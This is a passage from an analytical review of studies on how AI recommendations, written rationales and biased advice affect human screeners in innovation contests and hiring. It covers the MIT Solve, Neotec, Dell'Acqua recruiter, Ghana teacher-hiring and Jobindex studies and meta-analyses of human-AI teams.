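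Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) interpreted the evidence more cautiously in their conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They reported that screening was better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons. Adding reasons made screeners more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve screening further. They also warned that reasons might lead people to reject more of the promising but unconventional submissions.

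By 2026, this warning had become the paper's main finding. According to Wright, the latest version concludes that black-box recommendations improve decisions but narrative explanations do not. It attributes this to screeners who see reasons following the AI's mistaken rejections, which substantially increases false negatives. Okoone adds that reasons also reduced false positives, and that the judgment of four human experts was now the standard for correctness.

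The new standard may explain much of the change. Measuring the gap in average ratings credits screeners for every weak submission they reject. Judging each decision as right or wrong also counts the good submissions they reject by being stricter. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 100 submissions deserve to advance. Screeners who see only the AI's verdict reject 10 of these and 30 of the weak ones, while screeners who also see its reasons reject 20 and 40. Both groups make 70 correct decisions, but the second rejects twice as many good submissions, so "no difference in quality" and "many more false negatives" would both be true.

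Four experts are still a small panel for a question on which informed people disagree. If they were more lenient than MIT Solve's usual judges, the organisation would have been content with some of the "mistaken" rejections. The verdict on written reasons changed from "no better" to "harmful" on the same decisions, which suggests that it is sensitive to the choice of panel.

In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, discussed the submissions that experts rated highly but the AI had recommended rejecting. Screeners who saw only the verdict overrode the AI on these about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for screeners who also saw reasons. Reasons therefore roughly halved the number of productive overrides, which are overrides of wrong recommendations.

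Ayoubi's figures for mistaken rejections can be compared with the working paper's override rate for all of the AI's rejections, good and bad. When screeners saw only the verdict, they overrode 40 per cent of all rejections and 80 per cent of the mistaken ones, so they were good at picking out the mistakes. When they also saw reasons, they overrode 35 per cent of all rejections and 40 per cent of the mistaken ones, so they had nearly lost the ability to tell a mistaken rejection from a sound one. The comparison combines two sources, and Ayoubi was speaking in round numbers and didn't say how many submissions they covered, though out of 48 it can't have been many. But if it is even roughly right, reasons harmed screeners' ability to spot mistaken rejections more than the small change in overall agreement would suggest.

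The working paper does not break the quality results down by expertise, so it does not show whether the experts kept more of their productive overrides than the students did.

### How a rationale can replace checking

A narrative explanation doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its verdict. GPT-4 produced the reasoning, the percentage and the summary as one continuous text, with each word depending on those before it. Lane and colleagues stress that the reasoning is not a record of a decision, although it does affect the percentage that follows. A screener who reads "the team gives no evidence of demand" learns a plausible objection to the submission, but not whether the model would have passed the submission if it had included that evidence.

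The objection may still be correct, and she could check it against the application. Whether she does depends partly on how much effort checking takes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, and people accepted the AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos, a researcher interviewed there, argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. A rationale about the quality of a health venture is not much simpler, because verifying it means reading the application with the objection in mind, which is most of the work of screening it.

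The time limit made the problem worse. Screeners had two and a half minutes per submission, and reading 200 words of reasons takes most of a minute. Yet screeners who received reasons spent no longer on each submission than those who didn't. If they read the reasons, they must have spent less time on something else, most likely the submission itself. This would affect experts as much as students, since knowledge of global health is of little use to a screener who hasn't had time to read about the venture.

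Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks for 1,959 of the decisions, leaving out the staff session. They report that when the AI rejected a submission on objective grounds and gave reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. They take this as early evidence of AI interaction expertise, the skill of questioning an AI's output, but their regression doesn't support that reading. Among screeners with no recommendation, those who clicked about 2.7 times as much were 39 percentage points less likely to pass one of these submissions. Among screeners given a recommendation with reasons, for whom passing the submission meant overriding the AI, heavier clickers were still 11 points less likely to pass it. The regression therefore shows only that the link between clicking and rejection was weaker when screeners had reasons. Clicks are also an ambiguous measure, because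 someone who has already decided to reject a submission may click around looking for grounds.

If screeners don't check the content of a rationale, they have to judge it by how it reads. The conference paper found that screeners followed the AI more when its narrative was persuasive and its judgments on the different criteria were consistent. Wright quotes the 2026 version's claim that narratives "suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification", and describes an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a decision because they have read a convincing account of it. Fluency is a poor guide to whether a recommendation is right, because a language model writes equally smooth prose for a sound rejection and a mistaken one.

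Written reasons may sway screeners most when the AI recommends rejection. Okoone reports that the researchers connect this pattern with negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. A rejection also commits the organisation to nothing and can seem easier to defend, and the AI's rationale gives screeners a defence to use. But APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, which carries an extract from a press report, says that screeners also went along when the AI approved ideas that the experts thought poor.

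Checking the reasons carefully would not solve the problem either, because a correct verdict can come with incorrect reasons. When MIT Solve audited 80 verdicts from its live tool, staff agreed with 70. But in 53 per cent of the cases where both staff and the tool rejected a submission, staff thought the tool had selected at least one wrong reason for failure. They judged 63 per cent of the written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. A screener who overrode the AI whenever she found a faulty reason would therefore overturn many correct rejections. Unlike the tool in the experiment, the live tool sent uncertain cases to staff instead of giving a verdict on every submission.

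Domain expertise ought to help screeners spot false claims about their field. If an AI wrongly states in its rationale that a diagnostic device needs regulatory approval, a specialist may notice at once, while a business student probably won't. But most arguments about whether a venture is good enough contain no false statement. "The plan to reach rural clinics lacks detail" will be true of nearly any early-stage venture, and the screener has to judge how much it matters. An expert can easily think of more examples that support such an objection, so her knowledge may make it more convincing to her.

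Evidence from other professions is mixed. Digital Health Insights reports on an experiment in which explanations written by a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic accuracy, but the physicians' confidence became a better indicator of whether they were right. That would be useful in a screen where doubtful cases go to a second reader. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of professional consultants that MIT Sloan describes, is less encouraging. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author, thinks the way a language model responds when people challenge it conflicts with the independent judgment they are supposed to exercise. MIT Solve's screeners couldn't challenge the AI because everyone received the same fixed text. A system that responds to challenges might reveal its weak arguments to an expert or persuade her to drop a sound objection.

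The problem may not be confined to language models. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared algorithms whose workings employees of a large fashion company could inspect with ones they could not. As the title indicates, employees could make worse decisions with the algorithms they could inspect. Unlike a narrative explanation, an interpretable algorithm does at least show how it reached its answer.

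*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews how AI affects innovation, including the loss of independent checking, and suggests withholding rationales at the screening stage. It also describes the opposite error, in which evaluators score ideas written up by an AI too highly because they read well, whatever their quality. A screener may therefore read a polished application and an equally polished argument for rejecting it, and learn little from either about how good the venture is.

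### The Neotec experiment in Spain

Neotec, a public programme that funds early-stage technology companies in Spain, has tried a similar combination of verdict and reasons with a more useful mix of reviewers. It is run by the CDTI, Spain's innovation agency. According to Apolitical, a platform where public servants share their projects, the agency's technical staff had strong scientific knowledge but struggled to assess the social impact of proposals. Social impact had carried little weight in past evaluations, so applicants had little reason to provide good information about it.

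The agency worked with the Innovation Growth Lab (a research group) and an academic from Humboldt University to build an AI system with two parts. A predictive language model gave each proposal a numerical score for social impact, and Google's Gemini wrote a justification based on the proposal's anonymised text. At MIT Solve, GPT-4 produced both the reasons and the percentage, writing the reasons first. Here the score came from a separate model, so Gemini's justification can't be a direct account of how that model arrived at the score, even if it fits the score well.

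Spanish law did not allow the agency to randomise real funding decisions, so the researchers ran a "shadow" experiment in which reviewers made parallel assessments after the agency had settled the 2025 awards. This protected applicants from an untested system, but it also removed the fear of blame that may lead professionals to rely on an AI or to resist it.

Three groups took part: the CDTI's technical staff, volunteers from elsewhere in the agency, and outside specialists in social impact. At MIT Solve, expertise and affiliation went together, so no one could tell which mattered. The Spanish groups partly separate the two, because the outside specialists know the subject but don't belong to the agency, while the technical staff belong to it but are experts in something else. If knowledge of the field protects people from a persuasive justification, the specialists should move least towards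 a wrong score. If the protection comes from confidence based on general professional standing, the technical staff should resist too, though they have less reason to be confident.

Apolitical doesn't say whether any of this happened. It reports that all three groups found social impact very hard to predict and that AI information improved their predictions slightly but consistently, but it doesn't give results for each group. It also doesn't mention a group that saw the score without the justification, so the improvement could have come from the score alone. It is unclear what counted as a correct prediction. A young company that applied in 2025 has had little time to produce social impact, and if the researchers used expert ratings instead, the result would depend on which experts they chose, as it did at MIT Solve.

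The improvement suggests that reviewers can benefit from seeing a score and a written justification together, at least when they are judging proposals outside their expertise. In the MIT Solve working paper, screeners who saw reasons also did better than those who saw no recommendation. Small average gains could still hide cases where reviewers marked down good proposals because Gemini had written a convincing case against them. To find out, the agency would need to show some reviewers in each group only the score, and count how often each group corrected a wrong score.

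## Attention, overrides and bias in hiring

A recruiter gains less from reading a CV closely when she has an accurate AI. If the AI is right on 95 of 100 applications, reading all 100 closely can correct at most five mistakes. She may reasonably decide to skim, but then she will miss some of those mistakes, even if she knows a lot about hiring.

### A model of effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this decision mathematically. Each candidate is either suitable or unsuitable, and the AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Suitable candidates tend to get high scores, with probability density *a*·*s*^(*a*−1), and unsuitable candidates tend to get low ones, with density *a*·(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1). The number *a* is the AI's precision. When *a* = 1, the score carries no information, and as *a* grows, the two groups' scores move apart.

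The recruiter starts with a belief *p* that a candidate is suitable. After she sees the score, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P = *p*·*s*^(*a*−1) / [*p*·*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

She can now decide from *P* alone and be right with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. Or she can read the application closely, which takes effort *C* and always reveals the right answer. If a correct decision is worth 1 to her, reading closely is worth the effort only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

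A more precise AI makes the score a better guide to any one candidate, but it also pushes P towards 0 or 1 for more candidates, so the recruiter reads fewer applications. Dell'Acqua proves that the harm from reading fewer applications can outweigh the benefit of better scores. The table gives an example in which half the candidates are suitable and the effort of a close reading offsets a tenth of the value of a correct decision.

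| AI's accuracy alone | Applications read closely | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
| 95% | 16% | 99.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The combined accuracy of the recruiter and the AI falls as the AI improves from useless to fairly good, then rises again. The effort the recruiter saves matters more to her than her extra mistakes, so she is not being careless. An employer who cares about accuracy and doesn't count her effort is worse off.

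The model has no term for expertise, but an expert can probably judge a CV with less effort, which means a lower *C*. If so, experts should stay more attentive than novices using the same AI. For example, if the AI is right 85 per cent of the time and the effort of a close reading is 0.2 for a novice and 0.1 for an expert, the novice reads 32 per cent of applications closely and the expert 49 per cent.

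All of this depends on the assumption that a close reading always gives the right answer. Under that assumption, the recruiter and the AI together do at least as well as the AI alone, and algorithm aversion helps, because a recruiter who underrates the AI reads more applications and extra reading never worsens her decisions in the model. The assumption also rules out recruiters who override an AI that is more accurate than they are, as Dell'Acqua acknowledges, but his experiment included many of them.

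### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience in human resources, to assess 44 applications for a software engineering job. He told them to choose candidates on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew which applicants were above the required level. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

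He randomly gave each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, or one that reported the true answer. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback. The results cover the other 32 applications and include only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. In the table, the figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect.

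| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Decisions matching the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The evidence is weak for the paper's best-known claim, that recruiters with the worse AI were more accurate than those with the better one. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differ by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is clearer on the ten-point score (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments), but recruiters also score higher on it for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. The worse AI may therefore have improved their sense of when they were right more than their choice of candidates. An employer who uses only the yes-or-no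 decision would gain little from that.

The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the other recruiters did, and half as long again as those with no AI. But recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent about as long as those with none, so the times give little support to the claim that the better AI made recruiters less attentive. The model does not explain why the worse AI made people slower, because it assumes that someone who would read every application closely without AI can only read less with it. These recruiters may have spent the extra time thinking about their disagreements with the AI, which are more common when the AI is less accurate. They opened hardly any more sections of the application than the others did.

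This experiment compares levels of expertise, but only among recruiters, who rated their own experience. After the task, 72 per cent of them agreed that they had considerable experience in human resources or recruiting.

| Change in correct decisions, compared with no AI | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 75% AI | +0.4 points | +3.1 points |
| 85% AI | +2.5 points | +1.0 points |
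| Perfect AI | +16.8 points | +10.9 points |

From these results Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced recruiters produced almost all the benefit of the worse AI, because they were more likely to think for themselves. But he doesn't test the difference between the groups. For the 75 per cent AI, that difference is 2.7 points with a standard error of about 3, so the true difference may be zero. The less experienced group had only 49 recruiters, or about a dozen for each version of the AI. Both groups also slowed down with the worse AI, the less experienced by 9 seconds and the more experienced by 11, so it isn't clear that experience determined who paid attention.

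The gap for the perfect AI is larger (5.9 points, with a standard error of nearly 4) but still inconclusive. If the gap is real, experienced recruiters rejected more recommendations from an AI that was never wrong, much as the national-security forecasters discounted good advice.

Experience with AI may matter more than experience in hiring. The 30 per cent of recruiters who had used AI advice in recruiting before spent an extra 16 seconds on each application with the 75 per cent AI, compared with an extra 7 for the others. Their accuracy also rose more with it, by 4.6 points compared with 1.9. This would fit the idea of AI interaction expertise, but this group is just as small and the comparison has the same weakness.

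The task may have hidden an effect of domain expertise. Recruiters learn little about judging a stranger's mathematical ability from years in human resources. Without AI, the more experienced recruiters were right 73 per cent of the time and the less experienced 70 per cent, so the experienced group had hardly any extra skill to help them catch the AI's mistakes.

### Overruling good recommendations

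The recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was right in more than 99 per cent of cases, and had seen it answer correctly on all eight practice applications where they had its help. They still went against it on about 15 per cent of applications. Recruiters with the AI that was 85 per cent accurate were right only 74 per cent of the time, though they could have reached 85 per cent by copying every recommendation.

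Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, measured how much overrides like these harmed a real employer's hiring. They worked with a non-profit in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach for two years in deprived rural schools. Applicants answer six essay questions, and evaluators grade each answer from 1 to 5 against written criteria. Anyone with a total of 18 or more is invited to a day of interviews, group work and mock teaching, where different assessors decide who receives an offer.

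The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three procedures. In the first, only an evaluator's grades counted, and in the second, only grades from an early version of GPT-4 counted. In the third, an evaluator graded each answer, saw GPT-4's grade and then entered a final one. The assessors on the interview day did not know which procedure a candidate had come through.

| Share of all applicants | Evaluator alone | Evaluator with AI | AI alone |
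|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the interview day | 59.3% | 66.2% | 92.6% |
| Attended | 28.4% | 32.9% | 48.0% |
| Received an offer | 20.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% |
| Accepted it | 14.9% | 16.5% | 26.3% |

After adjusting for differences between applicants, the share hired was 10.9 percentage points higher when GPT-4 made the decision than when evaluators decided alone. When evaluators received the same GPT-4 grades as advice, the share was 1.9 points higher than when they decided alone, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

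Much of the gain came from GPT-4 rejecting only 7 per cent of applicants. The organisation hired about 55 of every 100 interview-day attendees from the AI-only procedure and 52 of every 100 from the evaluators' procedure. GPT-4 therefore produced more hires mainly by sending more people to interview, which an employer with few interview places could not do.

GPT-4 also seems to have ranked applicants better. Awuah and colleagues compared the 30 or so applicants with the highest grades under each procedure (more in practice, because of ties). Of the evaluators' top group, 31 per cent received an offer. The rate for GPT-4's top group was 25 percentage points higher. When two evaluators independently graded the same answer, they gave the same grade only 44 per cent of the time.

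The advice achieved so little because evaluators seldom took it. When their first grade differed from GPT-4's, they changed it 28.5 per cent of the time and adopted GPT-4's exact grade only 19 per cent of the time. They were more willing to lower a grade than to raise one, revising in 62 per cent of cases when GPT-4's grade was lower than theirs and 23 per cent when it was higher. This resembles the stronger influence of rejections at MIT Solve, but it may be simply because GPT-4 usually gave higher grades than the evaluators, so a lower grade from it was a stronger sign that they had been too generous. Evaluators kept most of their strictness and upheld most of their rejections.

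Evaluators overrode GPT-4 about 8 percentage points more often on essays that applicants had apparently written with a language model than on others. A detection tool classed 45 per cent of the essays this way. The grading criteria did not mention AI use, but evaluators may have taken it as a sign of laziness or dishonesty. For half of the applications in the advice group, evaluators also saw GPT-4's written reasons, but these did not make them more willing to accept its grades on such essays.

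Evaluators' suspicion of essays written with a language model was a poor guide to who would do well in person. When GPT-4 alone decided, applicants who had relied entirely on a language model received offers at least as often as the rest, roughly 43 per cent compared with 37. When evaluators made the final decision after seeing GPT-4's grades, about 16 per cent of these applicants received offers, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. An experienced recruiter might call her dislike of such essays professional judgment. Before 2023, an effortful essay may well have been a good sign of motivation, but such knowledge can go out of date.

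When the evaluators disagreed with GPT-4, they also rejected its grade 12 to 14 percentage points more often over the last third of their applications than at the start. Practice seems to have made them more independent, even though they had little chance to learn in the meantime whether GPT-4's grades were better than theirs. The interview day normally comes about a month after applications close.

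All the evaluators were the organisation's employees or former fellows. Awuah and colleagues don't compare levels of expertise or report whether staff overrode GPT-4 more than former fellows did. Outsiders who knew less about the programme might have followed the advice more and, in this case, hired more teachers.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a similar drawback at 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant, and managers could overrule the rating. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired without it. Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who overruled the ratings more often hired people who left sooner. Managers were not randomly assigned to overrule the ratings more or less often, so those who did it often may have differed in other ways. The study compares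 managers by how often they overruled the ratings and does not show whether more expert managers made better decisions when they did so.

### Skimming and then disagreeing

A recruiter decides how closely to read an application, and later whether to keep her own answer when the AI disagrees. Because these are separate choices, she can read an application inattentively and then wrongly override the AI on it, even though these seem like opposite faults, one from trusting the AI too much and the other from trusting it too little.

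Suppose the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, and a recruiter is right 80 per cent of the time when she reads closely and 65 per cent when she skims. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, she will be right in 41 per cent of their disagreements after reading closely, but in only 25 per cent after skimming. She should therefore be more willing to defer to the AI when she has skimmed. If she keeps her own answer in half of all disagreements, however closely she has read, her accuracy will be 82.5 per cent with close reading and 75 per cent with skimming, both lower than the 85 per cent she would achieve by always following the AI.

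Something similar happened in Ghana, where evaluators learned at the start of each application whether they would see GPT-4's grades. When they knew they would, they spent about 10 per cent less time on an answer before entering their own first grade. They then kept that grade in most cases where GPT-4 disagreed. Grading still took 13 to 17 per cent longer overall than without the advice, because evaluators went back over the answer when GPT-4 disagreed.

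The results of the recruiter experiment also suggest both faults at once. Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI went against it on about 26 of every 100 applications and made about 74 correct decisions, compared with the AI's 85. They must therefore have rejected roughly 18 of its 85 correct recommendations and corrected about 8 of its 15 mistakes. They accepted the other 7 or so mistakes, some of which they would have made without any AI.

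So Dell'Acqua is right that these recruiters missed mistakes they might have caught, but they lost more than twice as many correct decisions by wrongly overriding the AI. This breakdown is rough because it combines two regression estimates. The same calculation for the 75 per cent AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all its mistakes, which is hard to believe. Their reported agreement with it (53 per cent) is also lower than the 61 per cent expected if they had ignored it.

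An employer who sees only one of the two faults may choose a remedy that makes the other worse. Warning recruiters that the AI makes mistakes could lead them to read more closely, or it could just make them stick to their first impressions more often. Experienced recruiters may be especially likely to stick to theirs, since they form a view of a CV quickly and have more confidence in it. None of these experiments tests that directly. A direct test would need to record how long recruiters at each level of experience read before they override a recommendation, and how often those overrides are right.

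### Biased recommendations

Even a recruiter who reads every CV closely may not notice that an AI favours one group of applicants. Suppose the AI prefers a white candidate to an equally qualified black one in 80 per cent of pairs. Each recommendation looks defensible because both candidates could do the job, so the bias appears only across many recommendations. Ten pairs are too few to be sure, because a completely fair AI would prefer the white candidate in eight or more of them about 5 per cent of the time. Knowledge of the job helps a screener see that an AI has undervalued a qualification, but it doesn't help her detect this kind of bias.

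*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington experiment, tested how people respond to a racially biased AI when screening candidates. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people who screened without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. In the strongest result, people given the biased AI's recommendations chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. This contrast suggests that the AI gave people a preference they had not shown without it, rather than strengthening an existing one.

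*BiasLab* describes its participants only as "people", so they may not have been recruiters, and it reports no comparison between levels of expertise. Its result is therefore better treated as evidence about how people in general respond to biased advice. Professional recruiters may resist such advice more because they have their own standards for a good candidate, or less because they have hundreds of CVs to get through. They may also have biases of their own. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2019) in which people chose from lists that an AI had balanced by gender. Balancing removed the gender gap in some professions, but in others people's own preferences brought it back.

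Kaya and Bogers studied professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, the system has first shown them a list of 100 AI-recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The data cover 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. The researchers measured gender balance by dividing the share of available women who were on a list, or whom a recruiter contacted, by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio below 1 means women had a lower chance than men.

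| Group of candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted after skipping the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted after checking the AI's list | 0.85 |
| – found on the list | 0.79 |
| – found in later searches | 0.88 |

The people the recruiters contacted from the AI's list were more balanced than its top recommendations, and the people they found afterwards were more balanced still. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produce fairer lists than either does alone, and suggest that reviewing the recommendations somehow improved the later searches.

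A simpler explanation is that the vacancies where recruiters checked the AI's list differed from those where they skipped it. Recruiters chose when to check, often according to how difficult a job seemed or which industry it was in. The AI made a list for every vacancy, so its recommendations can be used to compare the two groups. Its top recommendations, which recruiters did not influence, had a ratio of 0.71 where recruiters checked the list and, working back from the overall average, about 0.68 where they skipped it. That 0.03 difference between the vacancies could account for most of the 0.04 improvement in recruiters' choices that appeared to come from checking the list.

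A ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination either, because the comparison includes everyone with an available CV, whether or not they were qualified. If Jobindex fills many vacancies for electricians, recruiters will contact more men. The system also hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters would have to guess gender from other details to deliberately correct the balance.

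The Jobindex study has no lay group, but Kaya and Bogers did look at differences among the professional recruiters. They included recruiter experience in a statistical model of the gender ratio and found that differences between recruiters explained only 2.7 per cent of its variation. This doesn't show that experience is irrelevant to the AI's influence, because the model concerns how balanced the recruiters' choices were and doesn't test whether experience changes the AI's effect. Consistent differences between recruiters will also look small because each recruiter contacts about 23 people per vacancy, so the ratio for a single vacancy varies a great deal by chance.

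These two studies differ in more than the screeners' expertise, so they don't show that lay people copy a biased AI while recruiters correct it. The University of Washington experiment concerned race and the Jobindex study concerned gender, and the recruiters in Denmark could ignore the list and run their own searches. A fair comparison would give recruiters and lay people the same biased recommendations for the same candidates.

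*When Should Humans Override AI?*, by Gallaga, describes an experiment by De-Arteaga, who also led the child-welfare study, with Schoeffer and Kühl. The experiment examined whether showing people why an AI made a recommendation helps expose its bias. The AI used short biographies to predict whether someone was a teacher or a professor, and participants read the biographies and decided whether to override it. Some saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", while others saw words such as "he" or "she" highlighted.

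Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than those prompted by job-related words. The highlighted words gave participants a reason to distrust the AI in general but no way to identify its wrong predictions. An AI that uses the word "she" to predict that someone is a teacher will still be right about many women who teach. If an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, overriding an extra 5 in every 100 recommendations on suspicion alone will correct one mistake and create four.

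Gallaga doesn't say whether the participants had hiring experience, and the summary does not compare experts with novices. A recruiter who knows how teachers and professors describe their work might use the rest of the biography to decide which suspicious predictions to reject. She would need to do that for each person, because she could know that the AI is biased and still not know which of its recommendations to change.

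## When following the AI improves decisions and when it worsens them

A screener who follows most of an AI's wrong recommendations can still make better decisions with it than without it. If she is often wrong on her own and the AI is usually right, following it prevents more mistakes than it causes. A more accurate screener makes fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, so the same AI may improve her decisions only slightly or even worsen them, although she rejects more of its wrong recommendations.

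### From follow rates to accuracy

On a pass-or-reject decision, a screener can be right by following the AI when it is right or by overriding it when it is wrong. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, and let f_r and f_w be her follow rates when it is right and when it is wrong. Then

final accuracy = *a*·f_r + (1 − *a*)·(1 − f_w)

The table applies this to the hypothetical novice and expert from the discussion of wrong recommendations, and adds a hypothetical accuracy for each working alone.

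| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 60% | 80% |
| Follows the AI when it is right | 95% | 90% |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong | 85% | 50% |
| Accuracy with an AI that is right 50% of the time | 55% | 70% |
| Accuracy with an AI that is right 80% of the time | 79% | 82% |
| Accuracy with an AI that is right 90% of the time | 87% | 86% |

With the AI that is 80 per cent accurate, the novice's accuracy rises by 19 percentage points and the expert's by 2. But the novice still ends up one point below the AI, so her involvement adds nothing to accuracy, while the expert ends up slightly above it.

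The expert's small net gain is a larger gain partly offset by a loss. If her errors are unrelated to the AI's, then in every 100 applications she gets about 8 more right where the AI is right and 6 fewer right where it is wrong. The novice gets 28 more right where the AI is right and 9 fewer where it is wrong.

When the AI is right only half the time, the expert loses 10 points and the novice loses 5. The expert is much better at resisting wrong recommendations, but she also starts with more correct answers that a wrong recommendation can lead her to abandon.

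To find how accurate the AI must be before it helps, set the final accuracy equal to *h*, the screener's accuracy alone, and solve for *a*:

break-even AI accuracy = (*h* − 1 + f_w) / (f_r + f_w − 1)

This comes to about 56 per cent for the novice and 75 per cent for the expert. (The formula applies when f_r and f_w add up to more than 1, as they do for both screeners.) An organisation could therefore give both screeners the same AI, with 70 per cent accuracy, and improve the novice's decisions while worsening the expert's.

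A screener improves on the AI's accuracy only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces by overriding correct recommendations. The novice corrects 15 per cent of wrong recommendations and overrides 5 per cent of right ones, a ratio of three to one. She therefore improves on the AI only if it is right less than three times as often as it is wrong, which is an accuracy below 75 per cent. The expert's ratio is five to one, so she improves on the AI until its accuracy reaches about 83 per cent. When the AI's accuracy is above 87.5 per cent, the novice is more accurate than the expert because she overrides it less often.

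These thresholds assume that follow rates stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, but they may shift. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who knew their AI's accuracy agreed more often with the more accurate AIs. A screener who discovers that her AI is no better than a coin toss can ignore it and be as accurate as she would be without it. The table is most realistic when screeners don't know how good the AI is on the applications in front of them.

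Screeners may well not know how accurate an AI is on a particular kind of application, because its overall accuracy can hide large differences between kinds. For example, an AI that is right on 90 per cent of conventional applications and 50 per cent of unusual ones is right on 80 per cent overall if three-quarters of applications are conventional. If the expert keeps the same follow rates for both kinds, her accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent on conventional applications and falls from 80 to 70 per cent on unusual ones. Her overall accuracy rises by two points, but a competition looking for unusual ideas would be worse off.

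### Experiments that compare people, AI and both together

To test whether people and AI do better together, an experiment has to measure people alone, the AI alone and the two combined. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the spread in performance, with a correction for small samples.

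People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Both can be true, as with the hypothetical novice who gains 19 points from the AI but still scores lower than the AI alone.

How well people and AI performed together depended strongly on which was better alone. Adding the AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 when people were better, but the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with an experiment in which the tasks differed but the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy stayed the same.

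| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The accuracy formula gives a minimum for how often these participants rejected the AI's answers. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on the birds, they must have rejected at least 63 per cent of its wrong answers, even if they accepted every right one. On the hotel reviews, they must have rejected at least 5 per cent of its right answers, and more if they also corrected any wrong ones. The same kind of people were therefore selective when they were good at the task, but didn't help with the hotel reviews, which they weren't good at judging.

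These comparisons are between different tasks, so they don't directly show that experts use AI better than novices on the same task. The type of participant made no significant difference to the combined result. A doctor may know far more than a student, but if the AI is better than doctors at a particular diagnosis, she is like the people judging hotel reviews, who were also worse at their task than the AI.

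The better-of-the-two standard is also a little harsh, because researchers identify the better performer from the same results, so a lucky score by people alone can raise the standard. Most of the experiments asked people to choose among fixed options, with the AI offering a complete answer. On these tasks the combination fell short of the better performer by 0.27, which is discouraging for screening, a similar kind of task.

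Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded.

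The new analysis gives less support to the idea that people who are better than the AI gain from using it. Combinations beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were stronger. When people are stronger, comparing the combination with people alone is the same as comparing it with the better of the two, which is how the earlier analysis found a gain of 0.46. People in later studies may have received less useful advice, or the earlier gain may have come from the tasks researchers chose.

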